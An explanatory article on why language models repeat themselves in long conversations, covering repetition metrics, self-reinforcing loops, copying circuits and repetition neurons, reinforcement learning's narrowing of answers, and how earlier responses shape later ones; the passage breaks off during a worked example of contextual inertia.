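# Repetition in long language-model conversations, and whether a memory of past responses reduces it

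## What counts as repetition in a long exchange, and how is it measured?

Large language models tend to repeat themselves, both in conversations that run to dozens or hundreds of messages and when companies call the same model thousands of times a day for similar jobs. They reuse the same words, the same manoeuvres, or the same ideas in new wording. Developers have two main remedies. A repetition penalty lowers the score of words or phrases the model has already used as it generates text. A memory-aware design keeps a record of the system's earlier responses and uses it when producing or accepting the next one. How well either remedy works depends on which kind of repetition is measured, because over a long run a text's vocabulary can keep growing while its range of ideas shrinks.

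### How a model produces text

Models work in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step the model reads the text so far and computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a number the operator sets. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The leading token's probability rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at 2.

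The program then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a common variant, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities reach a set total such as 0.95. The program adds the token to the text, and the model computes new logits from the longer text, so from the second token on, its input includes its own output.

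The context window is the text a model can read when it produces the next token. A chat application usually sends the earlier messages again with each new one, since the model would otherwise have no access to them. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that about 80% of the text was duplicate across 5,000 real chats, and above 96% in chats of 50 turns or more. Because this duplication comes from resending messages, it would be high even if every answer were wholly new. The measure that matters to the user is response redundancy, the share of a response that adds nothing to what the same system has already said.

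A turn usually means one message from one party. But *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) counts a pair of outputs, one from each model, as a single turn, so its 25-turn conversations contain 50 outputs. A 25-turn conversation in one study can therefore contain twice as many messages as a 25-turn conversation in another.

Repetition also arises in two different settings. In one long conversation, the earlier responses stay in the context and can influence later ones. In a series of fresh calls, a program sends the same request many times with no shared history, as when a marketing team asks for a slogan a hundred times. Any resemblance among those slogans comes from the model and the request.

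### Four levels of repetition

The simplest form is the verbatim loop, in which the output repeats the same string of tokens without ending. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a model about the size of GPT-2 Large a passage about a lunar crater and decoded greedily. After one new sentence, the model repeated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" from then on. Human writers almost never do this. Back-to-back repeated sentences make up about 0.02% of the Wikipedia text that the researchers used. Other loops keep the same sentence frame and change only a noun. When Maiti and colleagues connected two models so that each continued the other's text, one exchange ended in a list that began "I like to go to the local pharmacy" and repeated the sentence with the post office, the library and the bank.

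At the next level, whole phrases or sentences recur in later turns. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) gives a clear example from a simulated chat between two colleagues planning a team event. The researchers had removed the part of the training reward that discouraged repetition, and from turn 14 to turn 19 the colleagues exchanged the same two thank-you messages, each of which reads well on its own. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) had already reported that in about a third of conversations with Google's Meena, some turn toward the end partly repeated an earlier one.

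A system can also repeat its conversational moves, meaning what a message does for the other person, such as comforting, advising or asking. For example, if a user brought up five separate worries and each time received a line of sympathy, four tips and an offer to say more, the user would notice the repetition by the third worry, even if every sentence were new.

Semantic repetition is expressing the same idea in different words. A model asked for business ideas might suggest an app that matches dog owners with walkers and, ten ideas later, a platform where busy pet parents find someone to take their animals out. Graders can also apply this standard within a single response. Under the rubric in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a response is repetitive if it restates one conclusion across its analysis, summary and final answer, even if the wording changes.

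A verbatim loop repeats wording, moves and ideas, but a response can also repeat an idea without repeating the wording or moves. A low score on a measure of repeated wording therefore rules out repeated wording, but not repeated moves or ideas.

### Measuring repeated wording

Most wording measures count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. Seq-Rep-4 is the share of four-word runs in a text that duplicate another one:

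$$\text{Seq-Rep-4} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of unique 4-grams}}{\text{number of 4-grams}}$$

Using this score to detect when a conversation goes wrong requires a window and a cut-off. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) studied speech models that listen and talk at the same time. They computed the score over windows of 32 words, each containing 29 four-word runs, and called a window repetitive if it scored 0.30 or above. They marked the start of repetition at the first of two consecutive repetitive windows, so that one echoed phrase would not count. They chose 0.30 by looking at samples. Below that score, a phrase recurred at most twice in a window, while in a sample at 0.31 a speaker said "you can just kind of get away" three times.

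The crater loop repeats a 13-word sentence, so a 32-word window contains only 13 different four-word runs out of 29, which gives a score of 0.55. The opening of the list of local shops scores 0.38 despite its changing nouns. A perfect loop scores lower the longer its repeating unit, and once that unit passes 20 words the score drops below 0.30. A model could therefore repeat one 25-word sentence forever without triggering the rule. Kim and colleagues also tried 64-word windows, which catch units of up to 42 words, and flagged slightly fewer runs, so long loops were probably rare in their recordings. They may not be rare in written text, where sentences are longer.

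The number of runs counted as repetitive also depends on the cut-off. On 20 long recordings of one model, Moshi, thresholds of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 flagged 17, 14 and 11 runs, respectively. Because a speech model's internal text can differ from what it says aloud, the researchers also transcribed the audio and applied the same rule. The internal-text score had missed about 30% of the runs that were repetitive in the audio.

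The windows that Kim and colleagues score hold only the model's own words, but they take no account of where one of its turns ends and the next begins. To isolate reuse between turns, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, take the set $G_t$ of unique 4-grams in turn $t$ and compute the fraction that appeared in any earlier turn:

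$$\text{overlap}_t = \frac{|G_t \cap (G_1 \cup \dots \cup G_{t-1})|}{|G_t|}$$

Exact matching makes this brittle. "I really appreciate your patience with this" and "I truly appreciate your patience on this" share no 4-gram, because the two swapped words break every run of four. ROUGE-L tolerates such swaps. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides by length. In its balanced form,

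$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{LCS}(A,B)}{|A| + |B|}$$

where LCS is the length of that longest common subsequence. The two thank-yous have five words in common order out of seven each, for a score of 0.71. Meena's developers used the same idea as a filter: a rule that discarded any candidate reply with a long common subsequence with an earlier turn removed most of the cross-turn repetition. ROUGE-L has the opposite weakness from exact matching, since two long responses on different subjects will share a fair number of words like "the", "of" and "and" in the same order.

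Perplexity, a standard score of how predictable a text is, does not help measure repetition. Lower perplexity normally counts as better, and loops score well because they are very predictable. In one comparison by Kim and colleagues, a broken fragment made up mostly of the word "a" scored 4.5 under GPT-2, while a friendly and sensible greeting scored 68.9.

### Measuring repeated meaning and repeated moves

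To compare meanings, researchers convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

Herbster and colleagues measure the sentence reuse rate, the fraction of sentences in a turn whose similarity to any sentence in an earlier turn exceeds 0.8. The 0.8 cut-off is arbitrary, and a sensible one depends on the setting. *Cohesive Conversations* (2024), which studies conversations between simulated characters, uses a lower threshold when a character repeats a line from the same dialogue and a higher one when the line comes from a different dialogue, since it is normal to say the same thing to two different people.

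A reader who saw "I am sorry you are going through this" and "It hurts to hear how hard this has been" in a row would say that both replies do the same job, since both express sympathy and neither asks or suggests anything. But they have no 4-gram in common, and their only shared word is "this", which gives a ROUGE-L of 2/17, or 0.12. An embedding model should place them closer together than two random sentences, but whether they clear 0.8 depends on the model, and a cut-off low enough to catch them would also catch many pairs that merely share a topic. Maiti and colleagues note more generally that word counts miss paraphrase and embeddings smooth over small differences.

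Catching that requires labels for moves. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, trained a classifier to tag each sentence of a supportive reply with any of ten tactics, such as validating feelings or giving advice. They then measure what they call stickiness. If $A_t$ is the set of tactics found in reply $t$, the stickiness of tactic $k$ is

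$$\Pr(k \in A_t \mid k \in A_{t-1})$$

which is the chance that a tactic present in one reply turns up again in the following one. By this measure models repeated their moves about twice as often as human supporters, although an embedding-based score, BERTScore, was nearly identical for the two groups. Stickiness needs a baseline of its own. If every reply used five of the ten tactics, picked at random, half of them would turn up again in the next reply by chance, and long replies have room for more tactics than short ones. Zhan and colleagues therefore also plot how often a tactic appears when the previous turn lacked it. The gap between the two probabilities is better evidence of a habit than either number alone.

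A second model can also judge repetition, but the details of its prompt matter a lot. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses a judging prompt that lists repetitive phrasing as one of several things to weigh under the heading "On-Topic", and includes the user's earlier messages but not the assistant's earlier replies. A judge given this prompt can detect repetition within a response, but not repetition of earlier replies.

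### Diversity within a run and between runs

The measures so far compare sentences or turns. For very long runs it is more useful to ask how far the conversation as a whole has moved. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, did this for closed loops of up to 1,000 rounds, a closed loop being a run in which models' outputs become their next inputs with little or nothing new from outside. They cut each run into blocks of ten rounds and computed one embedding per block. Writing $\mathbf{e}_{i,t}$ for block $t$ of run $i$, within-run diversity is the distance from the start of the same run:

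$$D^{\text{within}}_{i,t} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_{i,t}, \mathbf{e}_{i,1})$$

Cross-run diversity is the average distance between $n$ separate runs at the same point:

$$D^{\text{cross}}_{t} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_{i,t}, \mathbf{e}_{j,t})\bigr)$$

For fresh calls, which have no course to follow, only the cross-run figure applies, with each call treated as a run.

Within-run diversity can mislead when a conversation drifts to a new subject early and then circles there, because it stays far from its starting point while going nowhere. Kong and colleagues therefore also track the distance between neighbouring blocks, together with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different texts a set contains. Take $n$ texts, fill a table $K$ with their pairwise similarities, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which sum to one.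 Then

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The score is 1 if all $n$ texts are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. Two responses with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of about 1.4, so the second adds less than half a response's worth of new material. Dividing the score by $n$ makes it possible to compare sets of different sizes.

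To check whether such distances track meaning as a reader would judge it, Kong and colleagues had two strong language models rate the similarity of 200 pairs of blocks without seeing the distances. The ratings correlated with distance at −0.86 and −0.72, which is good support, though only from machine readers. A more serious problem is that nonsense can also score as diverse. When the researchers trained a model specifically for diverse output, cross-run diversity rose significantly, but the transcripts showed that this was because each run had degenerated into a different nonsense string. Estimates from few runs are also imprecise. The standard error of cross-run diversity averaged 0.066 with three runs per condition and half that with six.

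Some researchers combine several measures into one number. Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, multiply terms for topic variety, repeated n-grams and the similarity of consecutive utterances. They raise the repetition term to a power that they estimate from the word frequencies of the same dialogues, and that power ranges from about 1.4 to 2.4 across their conditions. Two dialogues in which half the n-grams repeat could therefore get repetition factors of 0.37 and 0.19, even though they are equally repetitive. It seems safer to report the components separately.

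### Growing histories and wanted repetition

Any measure that compares a turn with everything before it tends to rise as the conversation gets longer. A program that builds each response from five sentences drawn at random from a stock of 100 behaves the same way throughout, but the expected share of sentences that have appeared before is 5% in the second response, about 40% in the eleventh and 63% in the twenty-first. Herbster and colleagues acknowledge this bias in both of their cross-turn measures and plot an unmodified model alongside, so that readers can compare the two at the same turn. Comparing each turn only with the previous one, as stickiness does, avoids the bias but misses a system that cycles through the same three responses in order.

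Checklists have a similar flaw. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) credits each useful item once per conversation and counts later mentions as redundant. This is close to the definition of response redundancy, and it means that restatement never raises the score. When users gave no new information about what they wanted, redundancy rose from 44% at turn 4 to 59% at turn 12. When they did explain, it started lower, at 36%, and ended higher, at 77%. Models with more information looked more repetitive by the end because they had already covered the items on the checklist.

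Readers want some repetition. Xu and colleagues point to names, places and set phrases, which a long document has to repeat, and a program must spell a variable the same way every time. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) removes code blocks and formulas before counting n-grams for roughly this reason. The *Beyond Correctness* rubric allows limited emphasis, parallel steps in a list and one closing restatement. *AgenticAI-DialogGen* (2026) uses ROUGE-L between consecutive turns as a sign of coherence, although the same score is also used to detect unwanted repetition.

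People repeat themselves too. In the human conversations that *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses as a reference, a third of user turns only restate information already given. Zero repetition is therefore the wrong target, but the human rate may not be the right one either. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), people who chatted with a small neural chatbot gave the best ratings to a setting that reduced its repeated word pairs to below the human level. *Measuring Conversational Fluidity in Automated Dialogue Agents* (2019) found almost no correlation (−0.09 to 0.07) between n-gram repetition and human ratings. One plausible reading is that severe repetition ruins a conversation, but once it is gone, the remaining n-gram repetition matters little to whether people find the conversation good.

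## Why does a model get stuck repeating the same words?

A verbatim loop starts with an ordinary sentence. Once the model has produced it, the sentence becomes part of the input for every later token. If the model later produces the sentence's opening words again, the context already shows how those words continued, so the model gives that continuation a higher probability than it did the first time. The second copy then joins the context and makes a third more likely. After a few repetitions, every other continuation is much less probable. This tendency of a phrase to become more probable with each repetition is called self-reinforcement.

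### How each copy makes the next more likely

Xu and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 by pasting a sentence into the context 100 times in a row and recording the probability that the model gave each token of each copy. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 sentences from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

In all three sets, more than 90% of the tokens in the second copy had a higher probability than in the first. For example, the model gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. The probabilities rose with almost every further copy until they levelled off. The share of tokens that were the model's top choice also rose, and that share determines whether the loop continues under greedy decoding. The same happened with random strings, so the effect cannot depend on the sentence making sense.

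Sentences that start out more probable gain the most probability from being repeated. When Xu and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. This makes greedy decoding doubly prone to loops, because it builds sentences from the most probable tokens and then always picks the most probable next token, even when that repeats an earlier sentence.

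Sampling reduces repetition, but much more at the start of a loop than later on. If each token in a repeat of a 13-token sentence has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding will reproduce the sentence every time, because a token at 0.6 is always the top choice. Sampling will reproduce it about once in 770 tries. Once self-reinforcement has raised each token's probability to 0.9, sampling reproduces the sentence about 25% of the time, and at 0.99 it does so about 88% of the time.

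Xu and colleagues did not settle why the probabilities rise, but their training remedy, DITTO, provides a clue. They fed the model artificially repeated sentences and trained it to give each copy half the probability of the copy before. Afterwards, the probabilities fell with each repetition. Under greedy decoding, the share of repeated sentences dropped from 14.5% to 2.9%, and the model became slightly better at predicting ordinary text. Self-reinforcement therefore seems to be something a model learns and can unlearn. But it doesn't explain all the repetition, since 22% of four-word runs were still duplicates, compared with 1.1% in human text.

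### Repetition in the training text

One family of explanations puts the cause in the text that models learn from. Fu and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in 2021. They approximated a language model by one in which the next word depends only on the current word. Under greedy decoding such a model has to loop, because once any word comes up a second time, everything after it must follow as before. Some words are especially likely to come up again, and Fu and colleagues identified them by their inflow, the sum of the probabilities with which every other word leads to them:

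$$\text{inflow}(w) = \sum_{v} p(w \mid v)$$

Xu and colleagues objected that real models use much more than the last word. A probability that keeps rising from the second copy to the tenth cannot depend on the last word alone. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) partly revives the last-word simplification with a proof about idealised transformers, the network design behind most language models. As the context grows without limit, such a network's prediction comes to depend only on the current token, so repetition would follow from the architecture whatever the sampling method. That may matter for very long texts, but it does not explain the crater loop, which began within about a hundred words.

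*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) provides the main experimental support for the idea that models learn repetition from their training data. The researchers sorted the passages in five text collections by how often each repeated its own two-word phrases, split each collection into six parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

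To test causation, Li and colleagues then trained a model on complete collections but hid a random 60% of each passage's repeated phrases from its attention. On Wikipedia text, the share of duplicate two-word runs in the output fell from 47% to 10%, compared with 3.6% in human writing. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words only reduced it to 38%. Hiding repeated phrases also worsened perplexity on real text from 22 to 28.

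Li and colleagues also argue that rival remedies work because they happen to penalise repetition in the training data. Their evidence is mixed. Fu and colleagues had fused high-inflow word pairs into single vocabulary items. Fusing only the pairs that repeat within a passage worked nearly as well (44% duplicates against 42%), while fusing random high-inflow pairs made repetition worse (52%). The results for ScaleGrad, a training method that favours words new to the passage, support the argument less clearly. The full method reached 12% duplicates, compared with 18% when restricted to repeated words and 23% when restricted to an equally large random selection. Because even the random selection halved the untreated rate, something other than repetition in the data must account for much of the gain.

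The data account may also explain why chat models loop less than the raw models they come from. Llama 2, an open model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had a duplicate rate of 48% before any fine-tuning. The rate fell to 15% after Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, but rose to 54% when they instead used instructions they had built from Wikipedia text. The two sets differ in more than repetition, so the comparison is suggestive at best. In the OPT family of models, repetition dropped steeply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily.

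Models learn to repeat words because doing so often improves their predictions. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs in Wikipedia text and found that about half were grammatical, such as articles and conjunctions. Another quarter related to the article's subject, and the rest were stock phrases like "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence clearly lowered the model's probability for the subject words but not for the others. An article about generals keeps mentioning generals, so a model that can copy the word from a few lines up predicts the article better. This probably also explains why hiding repetitions during training raises perplexity.

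### Copying circuits, and what a comparison of 17 models can decide

The other explanations attribute repetition to circuits in the trained network that find an earlier passage and reproduce what followed it. The two accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests. When Li and colleagues hid repeated phrases from attention, they also removed examples from which a network could learn to copy, so their result fits either account. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that when training data contains repetition, a network develops the attention patterns it uses to recall earlier text sooner. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) uses this effect to improve recall by mixing repeated sentences into ordinary training text. Training on copying alone had also improved recall, but it worsened general language modelling.

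If the training text settled the matter, models of the same size that had learned from the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested this on 17 existing models, which different teams had trained independently. The test starts with two random tokens and takes the model's most probable next token. It then drops the oldest token, so that the model only ever reads the last two:

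$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \, p(x \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$$

After 96 such starts, the score is the fraction of paths that end on a single token which the model then repeats forever.

Several of the models were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. Among the smallest of these, a Pythia model scored 0.43 and a GPT-Neo model 0.05, although both are transformers built by the same laboratory. Two models of other designs, RWKV and Mamba, scored zero. Pythia models scored between 0.37 and 0.80 at sizes from 70 million to one billion parameters, while GPT-Neo models never scored above 0.05, even at 2.7 billion.

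For six of the seven Pythia and GPT-Neo models, the most common destination was the line break. The two larger GPT-Neo models reached it as readily as most Pythia models did but then moved on, while the Pythia models stayed there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token a model reaches and that something in the network determines whether it stays there. This is still a hypothesis, since the comparison covers only two model families. Fu and colleagues' inflow measure did poorly at predicting the destination. In 12 of 13 models the destination ranked in the top tenth of all tokens by inflow, but that was because common words have high inflow. Only one destination had higher inflow than other words of similar frequency.

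The comparison therefore shows that training text and size together do not determine this property. It cannot refute Li and colleagues' experiments, because they changed the training data and Vera Zúñiga only compared finished models. Those models also differ in tokenizer, optimiser and training schedule, any of which could produce the gap. The score may also have little to do with ordinary loops. On four of six models it fell to zero once the window grew to 16 tokens, and adding nine tokens of context changed it drastically. A two-token window cannot hold an earlier copy of a sentence, so the test has no bearing on self-reinforcement.

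Vera Zúñiga also compared Pythia with a version trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, and the score barely changed (0.46 against 0.43). This is weak evidence against the data account, because deduplication removes repeated documents, whereas Li and colleagues varied repetition within a passage. The deduplicated model also went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, so it still saw some documents more than once. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues found that the harm from repeated data peaks at an intermediate number of repeats, so a dataset outside the harmful range might show no effect even if the data account is right.

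### Induction heads, repetition neurons and repetition features

At each token, an attention head assigns weights to earlier tokens and passes on information mostly from those with the highest weights. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that has marked each token with the token before it. If "South Crater" appeared earlier and the current token is "South", the induction head attends to "Crater", which is marked with "South", and raises the logit of "Crater". Each further copy of the sentence gives the induction head another match.

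Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on reverse-engineering neural networks, showed how this works in small two-layer models. The evidence for large models is more indirect. They also concluded that induction heads appear to be the main source of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. If so, switching off induction heads to reduce repetition should also make a model worse at learning from examples.

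Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, studied neurons, the units in the layers between attention steps that each output a single number called an activation. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models and compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the loop began with its average over the 30 tokens after. In a small number of neurons, activation kept rising as the loop went on, much as the probabilities do in self-reinforcement. Most of these neurons were in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle of the network.

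Setting these neurons to zero from the moment a loop began eliminated up to 25% of loops, and up to 35% with the best settings. Increasing their activation caused loops in texts that had not looped before. In one example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention, so the neurons seem to trigger copying rather than favour particular words. Boosting randomly chosen neurons also produced many loops, though fewer, so a disturbed network may simply tend to loop. Hiraoka and Inui estimate that these neurons leave about 70% of the problem unexplained.

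Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) measured the damage that such interventions do in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples of letter strings, some with a pattern such as XHXH and some without, and asked it to label another. Switching off the 31 strongest induction heads, 3% of the model's attention heads, sharply reduced loops but also cut the share of patterned strings that the model recognised by 53 to 77 percentage points. Switching off more heads brought loops back. Switching off random heads also had some effect, so the heads that cause repetition are hard to isolate.

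Switching off neurons gave a better trade-off, depending on their position in the network. Switching off 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the network removed up to 40% of loops but lowered recognition by 38 to 68 points. Switching off the same number in the middle layers also reduced loops, and recognition fell by at most 7 points. Translation quality fell by less than one point on BLEU, a standard 100-point score, compared with up to 12 points for the late neurons. Doan and colleagues suggest that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate neurons that enforce it. The positions of the heads and neurons do not clearly support this explanation, because Hiraoka and Inui found them clustering in the same layers in only one of the three models they compared.

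A third approach studies features, the patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activations. The autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a stock of thousands, each ideally with one recognisable meaning. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for features that cause repetition in GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It counts a feature as a repetition feature if amplifying it raises a score of repeated single words to at least 0.4. On questions that ask for lists, amplifying the chosen features in one layer of Llama raised the score from 0.28 to 0.62, while amplifying random features barely changed it. This result is partly circular because the researchers had selected the features for this effect.

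Switching the features off is a fairer test. It lowered the repetition score from 0.28 to 0.19 on the list questions but only from 0.19 to 0.17 on ordinary factual questions. Any English text repeats words such as "the", so the ordinary answers probably had little excess repetition to remove. The features that appeared most consistently related to names, times and mathematics, which a text often has good reason to repeat.

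None of these interventions used a model with more than 13 billion parameters. They show that copying components can cause loops in small models, but not how much those components contribute to loops in the largest models.

### Copying from the context and falling back under uncertainty

Some of the 70% that Hiraoka and Inui could not explain may be a different kind of loop. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared two ways of getting a model to repeat the same text. They gave a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences, and under greedy decoding 82% of the outputs ended in a loop. For each loop, they built a second prompt containing only the looping text, written twice. Both prompts led to the same repeated tokens, so any difference inside the model had to come from how the loop began.

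After the pure copying prompt, a few heads strongly promoted the loop and others suppressed it. After the natural prompt, most heads promoted the loop slightly and none suppressed it much. Two heads were active in both cases, but after natural text they reached full strength only once the loop had gone round twice, when there was something to copy. Natural loops seem to begin without the copying heads, which then take over and keep the loop going.

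The two kinds also responded differently to nucleus sampling. After one natural prompt, the title of a film download page, the model repeated a title for another film under greedy decoding. With mild sampling it repeated the title from the prompt instead, and with stronger sampling it wrote an ordinary sentence about a film. After the copying prompt, the model repeated the same title at every sampling setting as it did under greedy decoding.

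The natural loops had high probability from the first round, while the copied ones started low and rose steeply. Part of that difference comes from the set-up, because a fragment with no text before it is always hard to predict.

Missing knowledge may start many natural loops. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) asked models for more facts than exist, for example by starting a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. Once the correct answers ran out, small Pythia models mostly repeated earlier answers and larger ones invented new ones. Pythia-6.9B likewise repeated answers early in training and invented them later. When the questions concerned fictitious people, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and repetition fell. Within a single output, the order was reversed.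 As a list grew longer, even the best models moved from correct answers to inventions, then to restating earlier facts in other words, and finally to verbatim repetition.

Uncertainty could cause loops even though the repeated tokens have high probability. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that once a model has fallen back on repetition, the fallback itself may raise the scores of those tokens. A program that looks for uncertainty in the next-token probabilities could then miss it. The link between the two papers is still an inference, because Mahaut and Franzon did not test whether their model lacked knowledge, and Ivgi and colleagues did not examine which heads were active.

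The way to stop a loop depends on its cause. If copies already in the context keep the loop going, it should weaken when a repetition penalty lowers the scores of the copied tokens or a program removes the copies. Neither step supplies missing knowledge, so a model that repeats itself because it has no more answers needs new information or permission to stop. In Ivgi and colleagues' experiments, random sampling reduced repetition but increased invented answers, which are harder for a user to notice. A repetition penalty would probably do the same, because lowering the scores of the five Olympic colours does not give the model a correct sixth. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters often stopped early or changed the subject, and as a result it gave fewer repeated and invented answers, but also fewer correct ones.

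## Why do later responses come to resemble earlier ones?

Later responses can repeat earlier ones verbatim, or resemble them more loosely by giving the same answer, following the same reasoning or making the same moves. This may happen because the model tends to give that answer even with no record of having given it before, or because the earlier response, now part of the context, makes a similar one more likely. Sending the same request in a fresh conversation helps to separate these causes, because the answer should come back only if the model tends to give it anyway. Deleting earlier responses from the context should reduce the repetition only if they are causing it.

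### Repetition without a history

Suppose a model gives each possible answer $y$ to a question with probability $q(y)$. The chance that two independent calls return the same answer is the collision probability:

$$\text{Coll}(q) = \sum_y q(y)^2$$

If the model gives one answer 90% of the time and two others 5% of the time each, the collision probability is 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025, or 0.815. The expected number of different answers in $k$ calls is

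$$\sum_y \bigl(1 - (1 - q(y))^k\bigr)$$

since each term is the chance that answer $y$ turns up at least once. In five calls, this model gives about 1.5 different answers. A model with ten equally likely answers has a collision probability of 0.1 and gives about 4.1. Even that model repeats itself about once in five calls, because it has no way of knowing which answers it has already given.

The collision probability cannot fall below a floor set by the distribution's entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread:

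$$\text{Coll}(q) \ge e^{-H(q)}, \qquad H(q) = -\sum_y q(y) \log q(y)$$

The inequality holds because the collision probability is the average of $q(y)$ over the model's own answers, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For the model with a 90% favourite, the entropy is about 0.39 and the lower bound is 0.67. For the model with ten equally likely answers, the lower bound and the collision probability are both 0.1.

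Reinforcement learning tends to lower the entropy of a model's responses, which raises the baseline similarity between them. Usually, the model answers a question once, a program checks the answer, and training makes correct answers more probable. Over many rounds, the model puts more and more probability on a few answers. This is useful when the most probable answer is right, but it leaves little probability for alternatives when that answer is wrong.

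Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, argue that this makes repeated mistakes predictable. They gave models maths questions and asked them to try again after each wrong answer. A model they had trained on single attempts gave the same wrong answer five times in a row on about 70% of the questions it failed. They also compared models before and after other teams had applied reinforcement learning to them. The share of answers that were new to the conversation fell from 78% to 66% in a 32-billion-parameter model, from 58% to 52% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 38% to 15% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smallest model already repeated most of its answers before reinforcement learning, which made an existing problem worse.

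The entropy argument assumes that each answer is a fresh draw from the same distribution, but in the experiment the earlier wrong answers stay in the context. The 70% figure would fit fresh draws if the most likely wrong answer had a probability of about 0.93, since 0.93 to the fifth power is about 0.70. That is plausible for questions the model got wrong every time. But the figure would also fit a model that has several plausible answers and copies whichever one it gave first.

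A history can also reduce repetition if the model uses it to rule out answers. Suppose the correct answer is one of the two that the first model gives 5% of the time each. Five calls without the history would produce it only 23% of the time. If the model dropped every answer the user had rejected, it would give the correct one by the third attempt.

Liu and colleagues trained models to do this over conversations of up to five or ten turns. The user's only feedback was a request to try again. A correct answer on turn $t$ earned $0.5^t$, so early answers earned more, and the reward included a penalty for repeats:

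$$\lambda \left(1 - \frac{E}{T}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the number of different answers, $T$ is the number of turns and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is $0.8\lambda$ for five identical answers and zero for five different ones. The share of non-repeated answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training. A three-billion-parameter model solved 88.5% of maths problems within five turns, compared with 79.7% after single-turn training. Peak success was more than 8% higher when the feedback was an instruction to try again than when it was blank, so the model was probably using the feedback.

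### Earlier answers as examples to follow

Language models learn from examples in their context. If a prompt contains three questions, each followed by a one-line answer, the model will usually answer a fourth question in one line. A conversation has the same structure, with each user message followed by a response. Nothing in that structure marks which responses were good, so a model can treat its own earlier guesses as examples of how to answer. Self-reinforcement makes a repeated phrase more likely, while learning from examples can carry over a whole approach, such as an assumption, an order of steps or a format.

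*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy and supplies the details one message at a time. John went twice a week for six weeks, and each session lasted two hours. Before the user mentions a price, the model speculates that insurance might cover 80% of the cost. The user then says that an hour costs $125, so the correct total for 24 hours is $3,000. The model calculates this total but then subtracts 80% for insurance, which the user never mentioned, and answers $600.

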